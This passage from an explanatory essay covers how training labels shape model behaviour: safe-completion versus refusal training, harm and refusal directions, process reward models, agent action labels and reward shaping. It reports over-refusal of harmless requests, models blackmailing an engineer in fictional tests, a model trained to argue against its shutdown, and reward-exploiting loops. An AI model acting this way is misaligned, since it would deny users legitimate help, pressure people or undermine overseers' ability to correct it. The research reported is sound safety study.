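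OpenAI also had people compare the models' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. This check is valuable because the reviewers never saw the content rules that shaped both the training and the automatic grading. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the two equally helpful in the rest. The new model also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe.

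The difference was larger between OpenAI's released models. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in many ways other than their safety training.

When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, the answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 requests related to dangerous biology, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse on one group, malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. A reward under which a small violation can gain more than it loses would produce failures of that kind.

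The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging answers instead of requests. The new training also gave the model a third kind of response, answering in general terms, and a refusal-trained model might have improved too if its labels had included that option. The three intent groups also contained different requests, so they differed in subject as well as intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) addresses this with a test of matched sets, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of roughly the same task.

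The safety score is closer to a state label than "refuse" is, because it describes a property of the answer. But like a label for hate speech, it relies on a written standard and goes out of date when OpenAI rewrites its content rules. The request also matters, because under the rules, the model should decline if a user states a clear wish to do harm, even when the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

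### Harmless words that set off a refusal

A model trained only on the label "refuse" learns partly to react to wording that happens to accompany harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates such wording by taking a harmful training request and deleting only the words that make it harmful. What remains might be "write a detailed tutorial on how to", which is innocent but which the model has often seen just before a refusal. The researchers found that harmless requests the models refused had representations closer to these leftovers than harmless requests the models accepted.

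This is the same causal confusion as in the driving model that learned to brake when the dashboard light came on, and its effect can be large. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but the training also led to refusals of more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic. Partway through training, the smallest model had a 10% chance of refusing an ordinary request.

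### Separate directions for harm and refusal

A model that refuses harmless requests may still represent them as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for this in several Llama and Qwen chat models.

At each word, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model places harmful and harmless requests in different regions, the arrow from the average harmless point to the average harmful one is a harmfulness direction. A refusal direction is the arrow from the average point for requests the model answers to the average point for requests it refuses. Researchers can add either arrow to the model's representation as it runs and see how the output changes, which they call steering.

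Zhao and colleagues examined the representation at two places. The first was the last word of the user's request. The second came slightly later, after the formatting markers that tell the model the user's turn is over. Requests that the model had handled wrongly were the informative ones, because for them harm and refusal come apart:

| Request | At the end of the request | After the closing markers |
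|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Near other harmful requests | Near other answered requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Near other harmless requests | Near other refused requests |

So the models sorted the requests by harmfulness first and then by their own response, and the two didn't always match. Refusing a harmless request about balloons would often be a failure of decision rather than recognition, under the distinction Hüyük and colleagues drew for maze agents.

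The two directions were also nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similarly low 0.16 in GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published.

### Could making a cake cause harm?

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the "harmfulness" direction might just be a second direction that triggers refusal. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues devised a question for which the two should push the answer opposite ways. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

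Without steering, the model replied "No". With the harmfulness direction added, it replied "Certainly", as if making a cake were dangerous. This direction can't simply push the model towards refusing, since models typically begin with "Certainly" when they agree to help. With the refusal direction added, the model still replied "No", and the researchers concluded that this direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

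In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, because a model that refused would decline to answer at all. The reader suggested that if the refusal direction mostly produced the word "No", it might not be a direction for refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal" mainly described what the direction does in ordinary use, and that it may work shallowly, by prompting words that express refusal. They left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer. If the prompt didn't restrict the model to two words, they expected it to decline to answer in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

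The reply seems right, but it weakens half of the original conclusion. If the refusal direction pushes the model towards words like "No", the cake question would get a "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed. In an example from the researchers' slides, the model correctly replied "Certainly" when asked about a plainly dangerous request, but replied "No" with the refusal direction added. Presumably the model had not come to judge the request safe. The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgments of harm, but much weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

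Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that reads the harm signal directly. It was about as good as Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, and did especially well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. In effect, they recovered a state label from a model whose safety training had supplied mostly action labels. A developer could then set the detector's threshold according to how serious each kind of error would be.

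### Where the concept of harm comes from

The models that Zhao and colleagues studied may not have learned what harm is from the label "refuse", because they had read a vast amount of text about crime, injury and cruelty before anyone trained them to refuse. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal for harm barely changed, so it evidently doesn't depend on the model continuing to refuse.

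A better way to find the origin is to look at a model before its refusal training. Researchers have done this with Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In 39 of these copies, the researchers computed harm directions for seven kinds of request, including violence, fraud and invasions of privacy, and measured how well each direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

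The AUROC was at first implausibly high, above 0.9 even in the copy saved before training began, when the network's weights were still random. A random network can't understand harm, but it responds differently to different words, and the harmful requests used different words from the harmless ones. The researchers got a more believable result when they used pairs of requests with the same structure, replacing only the harmful content with something benign. On these pairs, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the score rose during pretraining.

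Steering gave a similar answer. The researchers added directions from earlier copies to the finished chat model and counted its refusals. Those from the first copies mostly produced gibberish. Directions from about 100,000 steps into pretraining onwards could raise or lower the refusal rate somewhat, and those from after fine-tuning had a much stronger effect. The biggest single change in the directions themselves also came with fine-tuning. It looks as though pretraining supplies much of the concept of harm, and later training reshapes it and connects it more firmly to refusing. (Pretraining text may include conversations in which other chatbots refuse things, so even the early copies might have learned a little from refusals.)

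Adding a harm direction could make the finished model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it only modestly reduced refusals from the usual rate of about 30%. Something besides harm must therefore contribute to refusals, and an obvious candidate is the innocent phrases that appeared in harmful training requests.

The seven kinds of harm kept distinct directions throughout fine-tuning, even though refusal is the right response to all of them. Privacy and hate speech moved a little closer to the others, but the differences within the class came nowhere near disappearing. Unlike a medical network that learns only from the label "refer", the language model starts with many distinctions already in place, so a coarse action label is less likely to leave it without them. The greater risk is that training on the label will tie the action to the wrong distinction.

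### Training with reasons

If the difficulty is connecting the response to the right feature of a request, training examples that include the reason for the response might help. Several experiments in 2026 tried this.

Kim and Kim split ordinary refusals into two parts. One was the stock phrase, such as "I'm unable to assist with that", and the other was the explanation that followed, such as why counterfeiting is illegal. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only which parts of the refusals they kept. In the table of results for Llama 3.1 8B, each cell gives figures for two test sets:

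| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock phrase only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Explanation only, in general terms | 3% and 2% | 66% and 60% |
| Explanation only, naming the harmful act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

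The model trained on the explanations alone answered far more harmless requests and only slightly more harmful ones. The increase in harmful requests answered was a little larger for another model, Mistral 7B, which answered 4% and 6% of them after training on explanations alone, compared with 1% and 0% after training on the full refusals.

In the first two rows, adding an explanation to the stock phrase made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests, so most of the improvement seems to have come from removing the phrase rather than from adding reasons. Just moving the phrase from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share of harmless requests answered from 39% to 60% on one test. The last two rows are better evidence that reasons help. An explanation that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than one about "this kind of behavior", perhaps because it identifies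 which part of the request was harmful.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested the effect of reasons on a larger model and a more serious kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had found that some AI models would, for example, blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios where this served their goals. In the new experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such scenarios. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

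They then produced new examples in which the assistant behaved just as well but also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. As every example in both sets showed the assistant resisting the temptation, a label that recorded only the action would have been identical throughout. (The discussion was part of the answer the user sees, not private reasoning beforehand.)

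In a third dataset, the user, not the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. The user asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. This dataset worked as well as the best earlier one with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

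Training on the advice also generalized better. The resulting model did best overall on a broader automated test of behaviour, ahead of models trained on scenarios like those in the original test. Anthropic had seen the limits of training on such scenarios in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the original test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

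### A sentence that explains nothing

Rewriting an answer to include good reasons also changes other things about it, so de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried a much simpler case in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned a small model on maths problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects, such as what gift to buy. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When they began each training solution with a sentence stating that the assistant always puts its final answer in a box, the model boxed 94.5%.

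That sentence is more of a rule than a reason, but it tells the model that boxing isn't just for maths. Strangely, when the researchers replaced it with a control sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model boxed 62.5% of its answers. They have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%, so the content of the sentence matters, but a good part of the benefit came from adding any sentence at all. Neither Kim and Kim nor Kutasov and colleagues included such a control, and some of the improvement they attribute to reasons may have a similar cause.

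Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. In new situations, it did so most strongly when the training examples had explained why its survival mattered. A developer who includes reasons therefore has to check them as carefully as the actions, because a mistaken reason may affect behaviour in more situations than a mistaken label.

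It is less clear how long the effects of such training last. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its principles and stories of well-behaved AIs, and report that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on answers that reflected a written philosophy, and found that further training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase the behaviour while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better when they mixed the model's own answers to ordinary questions into the original fine-tuning data.

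## Reasoning steps and agent actions: labels based on how things turn out

Developers can also label a model's reasoning one step at a time. A language model solving a maths problem usually writes out its working, and a process reward model scores each step. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as rewards when they train the model that writes the solutions. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution one score, and usually learns from whether final answers were right.

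Training a process reward model requires labeled reasoning steps. One common way to label them is to mark each step as correct or incorrect. This is a state label, because a step stays correct or incorrect whatever anyone does next. The other common way is to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it gets the right answer. This continuation label is closer to an action label, because it measures whether the step was a good one for the model that continues from it.

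### A wrong step that leads to the right answer

Suppose that pens come in boxes of 12, and a teacher buys 7 boxes and hands out 15 pens. How many are left? The answer is 84 − 15, or 69, but the model's first step is "7 × 12 = 74". A language model then continues from this step eight times. In six continuations it notices the slip, recalculates and gets 69. In the other two it carries on from 74 and gets 59. The step could receive any of these labels:

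| Question | Label |
|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | No |
| What share of continuations succeed? (soft label) | 6/8, or 0.75 |
| Does at least one continuation succeed? (hard label) | Yes |

Conversely, a correct step just before a difficult part of a solution can score 0 out of 8 because the model fails later. If a weaker model that never rechecks its work had continued from "7 × 12 = 74", that step would have scored 0 out of 8 instead of 6.

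Running more continuations makes the soft label more precise, but it can make the hard label worse. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the chance that at least one of n recovers is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and over 99% with 64.

### Step labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems came from MATH, a collection of difficult school-level questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. To make good use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

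For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first bad step. This kept the work manageable and spared them from judging the later steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that it can be unclear what "correct" means after the first error. In the pens example, "74 − 15 = 59" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

The researchers tested the process reward model on 500 other MATH problems by having it choose from up to 1,860 solutions to each. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, well above the scores of an outcome reward model and of majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

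The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels again did better than labels for whole solutions, whether those came from the large model or from checking the final answer. This is probably because a step label shows where the mistake is, while a model trained on whole-solution labels has to learn to find mistakes without that information.

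### Step labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues replaced them with labels derived from continuations in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They collected about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model continued each solution eight times from every step, and the researchers trained on the hard labels.

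The researchers also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. With a 70-billion-parameter model and four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which the researchers attributed to wrong steps that happened to lead to a right answer.

The labels were still useful. When the reward models chose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model, they picked correct answers for 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of MATH problems, compared with 92.6% and 45.3% for outcome reward models. When the researchers used the step scores as rewards to train Mistral 7B, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with outcome rewards raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

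Wang, Li and colleagues also report that their labels worked better on MATH than the human labels published by Lightman and colleagues. But their dataset was four times as large, and the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, while the reward models had to score solutions by other models. Wang, Li and colleagues do not conclude that continuations are more accurate than people.

### Choosing answers and finding mistakes

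A fairer comparison came from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of step label and tested each in two ways:

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers when choosing from 8 solutions | Finding the first error (F1) |
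|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, from Lightman and colleagues | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The third column is an average over seven maths tests. The last column comes from ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. (F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.)

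The three models rank in opposite orders on choosing answers and finding errors. They differ little in choosing answers, and taking the majority answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are large in finding errors, where the model trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data.

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that models often reach a right answer through wrong working, especially on harder problems. A reward model should mark such a solution down, but a test that checks only final answers can penalise it for doing so. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38% of cases on average, while one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in 4%.

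The two kinds of score should also be combined differently. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a reasonable estimate of the chance that the whole solution is sound. A continuation score already estimates the chance of reaching the correct final answer, so multiplying such scores counts the same risk repeatedly. For models trained on continuations, Zhang and colleagues got the best results by using only the last step's score, which makes sense but largely turns the process reward model into an outcome reward model.

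To address this, they kept a solution only if the continuation labels and the judging model put its first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 examples, yet training on the rest gave much better results on ProcessBench than training on the full set of continuation labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 million examples filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. The smaller model also reached 67.6% when choosing answers, finally beating the majority vote.

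### When the model corrects itself

Results are mixed on whether better models produce better continuation labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger models gave better labels. More recently, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from seven models with human labels and reported F1 scores from 0.52 to 0.70. The best labels came from a maths model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the worst came from three general models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

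This may be because a model that is good at correcting itself can recover from a wrong step, as in the pens example. But the seven models also differed in whether they had specialised in maths, so the comparison doesn't confirm this explanation.

The mistakes carry over to the reward model. One problem was to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A step in the solution treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on continuations gave this step 88.9 out of 100.

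Xie and colleagues reduce the problem by having a second language model read each successful continuation. If the continuation reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the labelled step, they count it as a failure. All six successes in the pens example would become failures, and "7 × 12 = 74" would get 0 out of 8. They then retrain the reward model several times, replacing labels that strongly conflict with its predictions. The F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the first change and to 57.4 with both. The final model gave the step about 481 a score of 35.8. It was again only slightly better than the majority vote at choosing answers. With solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, it was right 75.9% of the time and the majority vote 75.8%.

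*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that "correct" labels are least reliable when only a few continuations succeeded, and recommends favouring solutions whose steps have more successful continuations.

*LeanPRM* (2026) labels proof steps without using continuations to finish the proof. It translates each step into Lean, a formal language whose software checks whether the step follows. The label therefore depends on the translation. In one example, a mathematically sound step was marked wrong because its Lean version referred to a known theorem in a form the software didn't accept.

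*LeanPRM* also shows why "correct" must be defined. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Over the course of training, a model trained on LeanPRM's labels flagged more and more steps before the first error marked in ProcessBench. The paper attributes most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but does not test that explanation directly.

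### Correct but useless

A step can be correct and still make no progress, for example by restating the problem. Lightman and colleagues' detailed instructions told labellers to mark a step "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable, and "positive" only if it also made progress towards the solution. The labels therefore combined judgments of correctness and usefulness. Because the researchers stored neutral and positive as different labels, they could separate the two judgments later. Their best method of scoring solutions treated neutral steps as good.

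Usefulness matters when a model chooses what to do next. Early in the project, labellers advanced solutions by approving one step at a time, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable but neutral steps.

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success. Suppose the model solves the pens problem in all eight attempts from the beginning, but only six times out of eight after writing "7 × 12 = 74". The soft label of 0.75 looks respectable, while the progress label is 0.75 − 1, or −0.25, and shows that the step did harm. A step that merely restates the problem gets about zero. (This compares a step with the position before it, much as an advantage in reinforcement learning compares a move with the alternatives.)

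*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that combines how often the model in training succeeds from the new step with how much the step improves a separate reference model's chances of success. The choice of reference model matters because a model that corrects every mistake would succeed eight times out of eight both before and after "7 × 12 = 74", so the step would appear harmless. Progress labels can detect some wrong steps that ordinary continuation labels miss, but they still depend on which model continues the solution.

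Judging usefulness directly isn't easy either. *PRO-Step* (2026) labels the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions, and compares its labelling model's judgments with those of a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models' agreement was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added useful new information.

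### Trying every action from the same point

A software agent that uses tools on someone's behalf constantly has to decide whether it is more useful to act, look something up, ask the user or hand the task to a person. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that it is often unclear whether a single such action is correct, so developers have to estimate its quality from the eventual outcome.

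Ordinary records show only the outcome of the action the agent took. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, to find the outcomes of other actions too. They saved the state of the simulation at 1,036 decision points. From each one, they tried every available kind of action (asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one) and then let the original agent finish the task. Each of the 3,115 resulting labels combines a reward for success with penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible changes.

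The researchers repeated the labelling three times, changing only the random seed, and the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points (48%). This happened even though the agent always chose its most likely next word, which should make its behaviour nearly repeatable. With one continuation per action, a small early difference can evidently decide which action appears best.

The averages were more stable. The best single action to use everywhere was the same in all three repetitions. The researchers had also trained a controller, a small language model that tells the agent which kind of action to take, and it beat that fixed action on average each time. So unreliable individual labels can still support a conclusion about a large group of decisions, though the controller's advantage disappeared on 89 new families of tasks.

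Another test varied where the missing information could be found. Suppose a user asks the agent to text Sam, and the agent doesn't have Sam's number. The agent should look the number up if it is in the contacts list, but ask the user if only the user knows it. Liu and colleagues built 24 pairs of situations that differed in this way, so each pair had one situation where the agent should look and one where it should ask. The controller favored looking things up in both and got 0 of the 24 pairs right, while random guessing would have got about six.

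The labels recorded which action had turned out best but not where the missing information was, which is what made that action best. A state label such as "only the user knows this" would have recorded this, and the right action would follow from it. However, the study did not train a controller on such labels. Better labels alone might not have fixed the problem, because the study also attributes it to the text that the controller reads, which may not make the distinction clear enough.

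### The best action in hindsight

An agent's best action also depends on what it knows at the time, and simulated outcomes can easily misrepresent that knowledge. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) studies this in a simulated chemical plant where the readings from a group of sensors stop changing, either because a network link has failed or because an electronic module has frozen. The two faults look identical to the operator but need different repairs, and the wrong repair lets the plant drift towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and usually reveals which fault it is.

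Suppose both faults are equally likely. In the simulation's cost points, tracing costs 0.2, either repair 2 and a shutdown 100. To keep the example simple, suppose also that tracing is always right and the wrong repair always ends in a shutdown:

| First action | Cost if the link failed | Cost if the module froze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the link | 2 | 102 | 52 |
| Replace the module | 102 | 2 | 52 |
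| Trace the link, then make the right repair | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A hindsight label comes from simulating each action with the true fault, so it uses only one of the two middle columns. The right repair beats tracing by 0.2 points in either column. A belief label averages over both faults, weighted by how likely each is given what the operator has seen, and tracing then scores highest by a wide margin.

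Mohammadi Ruzbahani simulated 9,908 decisions this way, pairing each ambiguous incident with a version caused by the other fault. Under hindsight labels, gathering evidence was the best choice in just over 1% of all decisions. Under belief labels, it was the best choice in 15.5% of the decisions that involved the two lookalike faults in a natural mix of incidents. In a stress set with more high-stakes incidents, the share was 33.1% where no backup channel could deliver the readings.

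He then trained the same kind of model, gradient-boosted trees, on each set of labels. Regret here is how much more the chosen action costs than the best one available. These are the differences on new incidents, scored with belief labels:

| Test decisions | Change in regret from training on belief labels |
|---|---|
| Stress set, all decisions | −11% |
| Stress set, lookalike faults without a backup channel | −27% |
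| Natural set, all decisions | −2%, not significant |

When he scored the models with hindsight labels instead, the reduction was 9% and no longer significant for all stress decisions, but 21% and still significant for lookalike faults without a backup. A neural network also did slightly better with belief labels, though most of its differences were not significant. One on the natural set was.

The gains may seem small for labels that disagree so sharply about tracing. This is because the model learned to predict the cost of every action. In the example, the hindsight label for "repair the link" is 2 in half of the training cases and 102 in the other half. The operator's evidence is the same in both, so a model with enough data predicts the average, 52, and ranks tracing as better. Mohammadi Ruzbahani proves that, if the probabilities are right, both sets of labels lead to the same predictions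 with unlimited data, but hindsight labels are noisier.

This would not work if the dataset stored only the name of the best action. Half the examples would then be labelled "repair the link" and half "replace the module", and a model would not learn to trace however much data it had. Hindsight labels are also a poor standard for grading, because an operator who sensibly checks first would be marked wrong.

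It is also a mistake to label every action as if the more likely fault were certain. In both sets, when scored with belief labels, models trained on such labels had significantly more regret than those trained on hindsight labels. Moderate errors in the probabilities did no measurable harm. A developer who can only estimate how likely each fault is should therefore keep that uncertainty in the label.

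### Who carries on after the labelled step

The labels for the chemical plant depend on a fixed set of rules that is assumed to take over after the first action. These rules use the result of a trace but not the diagnosis that a human operator sends back when the defender escalates the problem. As a result, escalating was never the best action for the lookalike faults, even though the operator's diagnosis is right 85% of the time in the simulation.

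Liu and colleagues' labels measure what happens when the controller directs one turn and the original agent then takes over. If the controller keeps intervening, the original agent no longer finishes the task as it did during labelling. When the controller directed the agent throughout, the average score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the controller had to hand back control after proposing the same action three times in a row, the score rose by 0.03 instead, although this version made more critical errors than the agent alone. The mismatch between labelling and use probably explains part of the fall, but the researchers did not isolate its effect.

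The labels can fail completely if the continuations don't run to the end. In a second environment, Liu and colleagues saved time by stopping each continuation after a fixed number of turns, but the scoring software gave zero to any conversation that hadn't ended naturally. Handing the task to a person ended the conversation at once, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The trained controllers chose it in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers traced this to the labels and drew no conclusion about the controllers' ability.

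Continuation labels are still useful when a developer wants to choose the next step for a particular model. A correct step that this model can't build on may be a bad choice, and a continuation label will reflect that. The label becomes a problem when someone treats it as a fact about the step or keeps using it after replacing the model. Labels such as "this step is wrong" and "the link has failed" remain true whichever model continues from there.

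The labels are easier to update for a change in costs than for a change in the rules that take over after the first action. Mohammadi Ruzbahani stored each action's total cost and how often it led to a shutdown, so he could recalculate every label for shutdown costs from 25 to 400 points without running the simulator again. To change the rules, he would have to repeat all 926,764 simulations.

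## Rewards: scoring outcomes or scoring moves

OpenAI's safe-completion reward scores a finished answer, while a progress label scores a single reasoning step. The designer of a reinforcement learning agent can similarly reward an outcome, such as arriving at a destination, or score each move against the best one available. An outcome reward resembles a state label because it defines what is good regardless of how the agent gets there, and a score for a move resembles an action label.

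A corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, can show the difference. An agent moves one cell at a time by pressing a button marked "left" or "right", except that pressing "left" in cell 1 leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses 10% of its value for each move of delay.

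The value V(s) of a cell is the total discounted reward that the agent will collect from there if it always makes the best move. This is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the total if the agent presses button a now and makes the best moves afterwards. In cell 2, "right" leads to cell 3 and is worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, while "left" leads to cell 1 and is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729. The advantage compares a move with the best one available in the same cell:

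A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In cell 2, "left" therefore has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.9, or −0.171. The best move always has an advantage of 0.

| Cell | V | Q of "right" | Q of "left" | Advantage of "right" | Advantage of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 |

Advantages are easier to learn from because every press gets an informative score. An agent with only the outcome reward gets 0 for every press until it happens to reach cell 4.

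### Swapping the controls

Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. The outcome reward is still 1 for entering cell 4, so an agent that retrains on it will learn the new controls and reach the goal as quickly as before.

The old advantages still give "right" a perfect score of 0 in every cell. An agent that follows them moves to cell 1 and pushes against the wall forever. Retraining it with the old advantages as rewards doesn't help, because pressing "left" three times to get from cell 1 to the goal would earn a total reward of about −0.39, while pressing "right" earns 0. The driving model that had copied drivers in Boston had a similar problem in Singapore, until researchers let it practise with a reward for reaching its goal.

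Some changes make an outcome reward wrong too. If the goal moves to cell 1, the old reward sends the agent to the wrong end of the corridor, just as the old advantages do. But the designer can fix the reward by moving one number, whereas she would have to recalculate all the advantages.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Because outcome rewards can be slow to learn from, designers often add bonuses along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and can do so forever. Randløv and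 Alstrøm had this problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to take back the 3 points whenever the bicycle retreats. In general, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

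bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such a bonus never changes which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer picks. The bonus lowers the action value of every move in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the moves keep their order. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless too.) Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

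The advantages in the corridor are a shaped version of the outcome reward. If each cell's potential is its value, and cell 4's is 0, then moving from cell 2 to cell 1 earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, which is −0.171 again.

The guarantee holds in any environment, including the corridor with swapped controls, because the bonus depends on the cell the agent actually enters. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0 whichever button causes it. A table of advantages attaches the score to the button instead, so "left" keeps its −0.171 even after it starts to lead to cell 3. A designer can therefore get the faster learning without tying the reward to one set of controls, as long as she scores where each move led.

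### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Many designers learn a reward from people's preferences instead of writing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two short clips of behaviour, or two answers from a chatbot, and choose the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward that would explain their choices, and the result depends on what the designers assume about how people choose.

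The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. I will call this the outcome model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. In their decision model, a person adds up the advantages of the moves in each clip. Both models turn the difference between the two totals, d, into a probability of preferring the first clip:

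p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes on the way to a destination. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the outcome model predicts an even split. Each step away wastes 2 points, one for the step and one for the step back, so the advantages add up to −4 in that clip and 0 in the other. The decision model therefore predicts a 98% to 2% split in favour of the clip that moves towards the destination.

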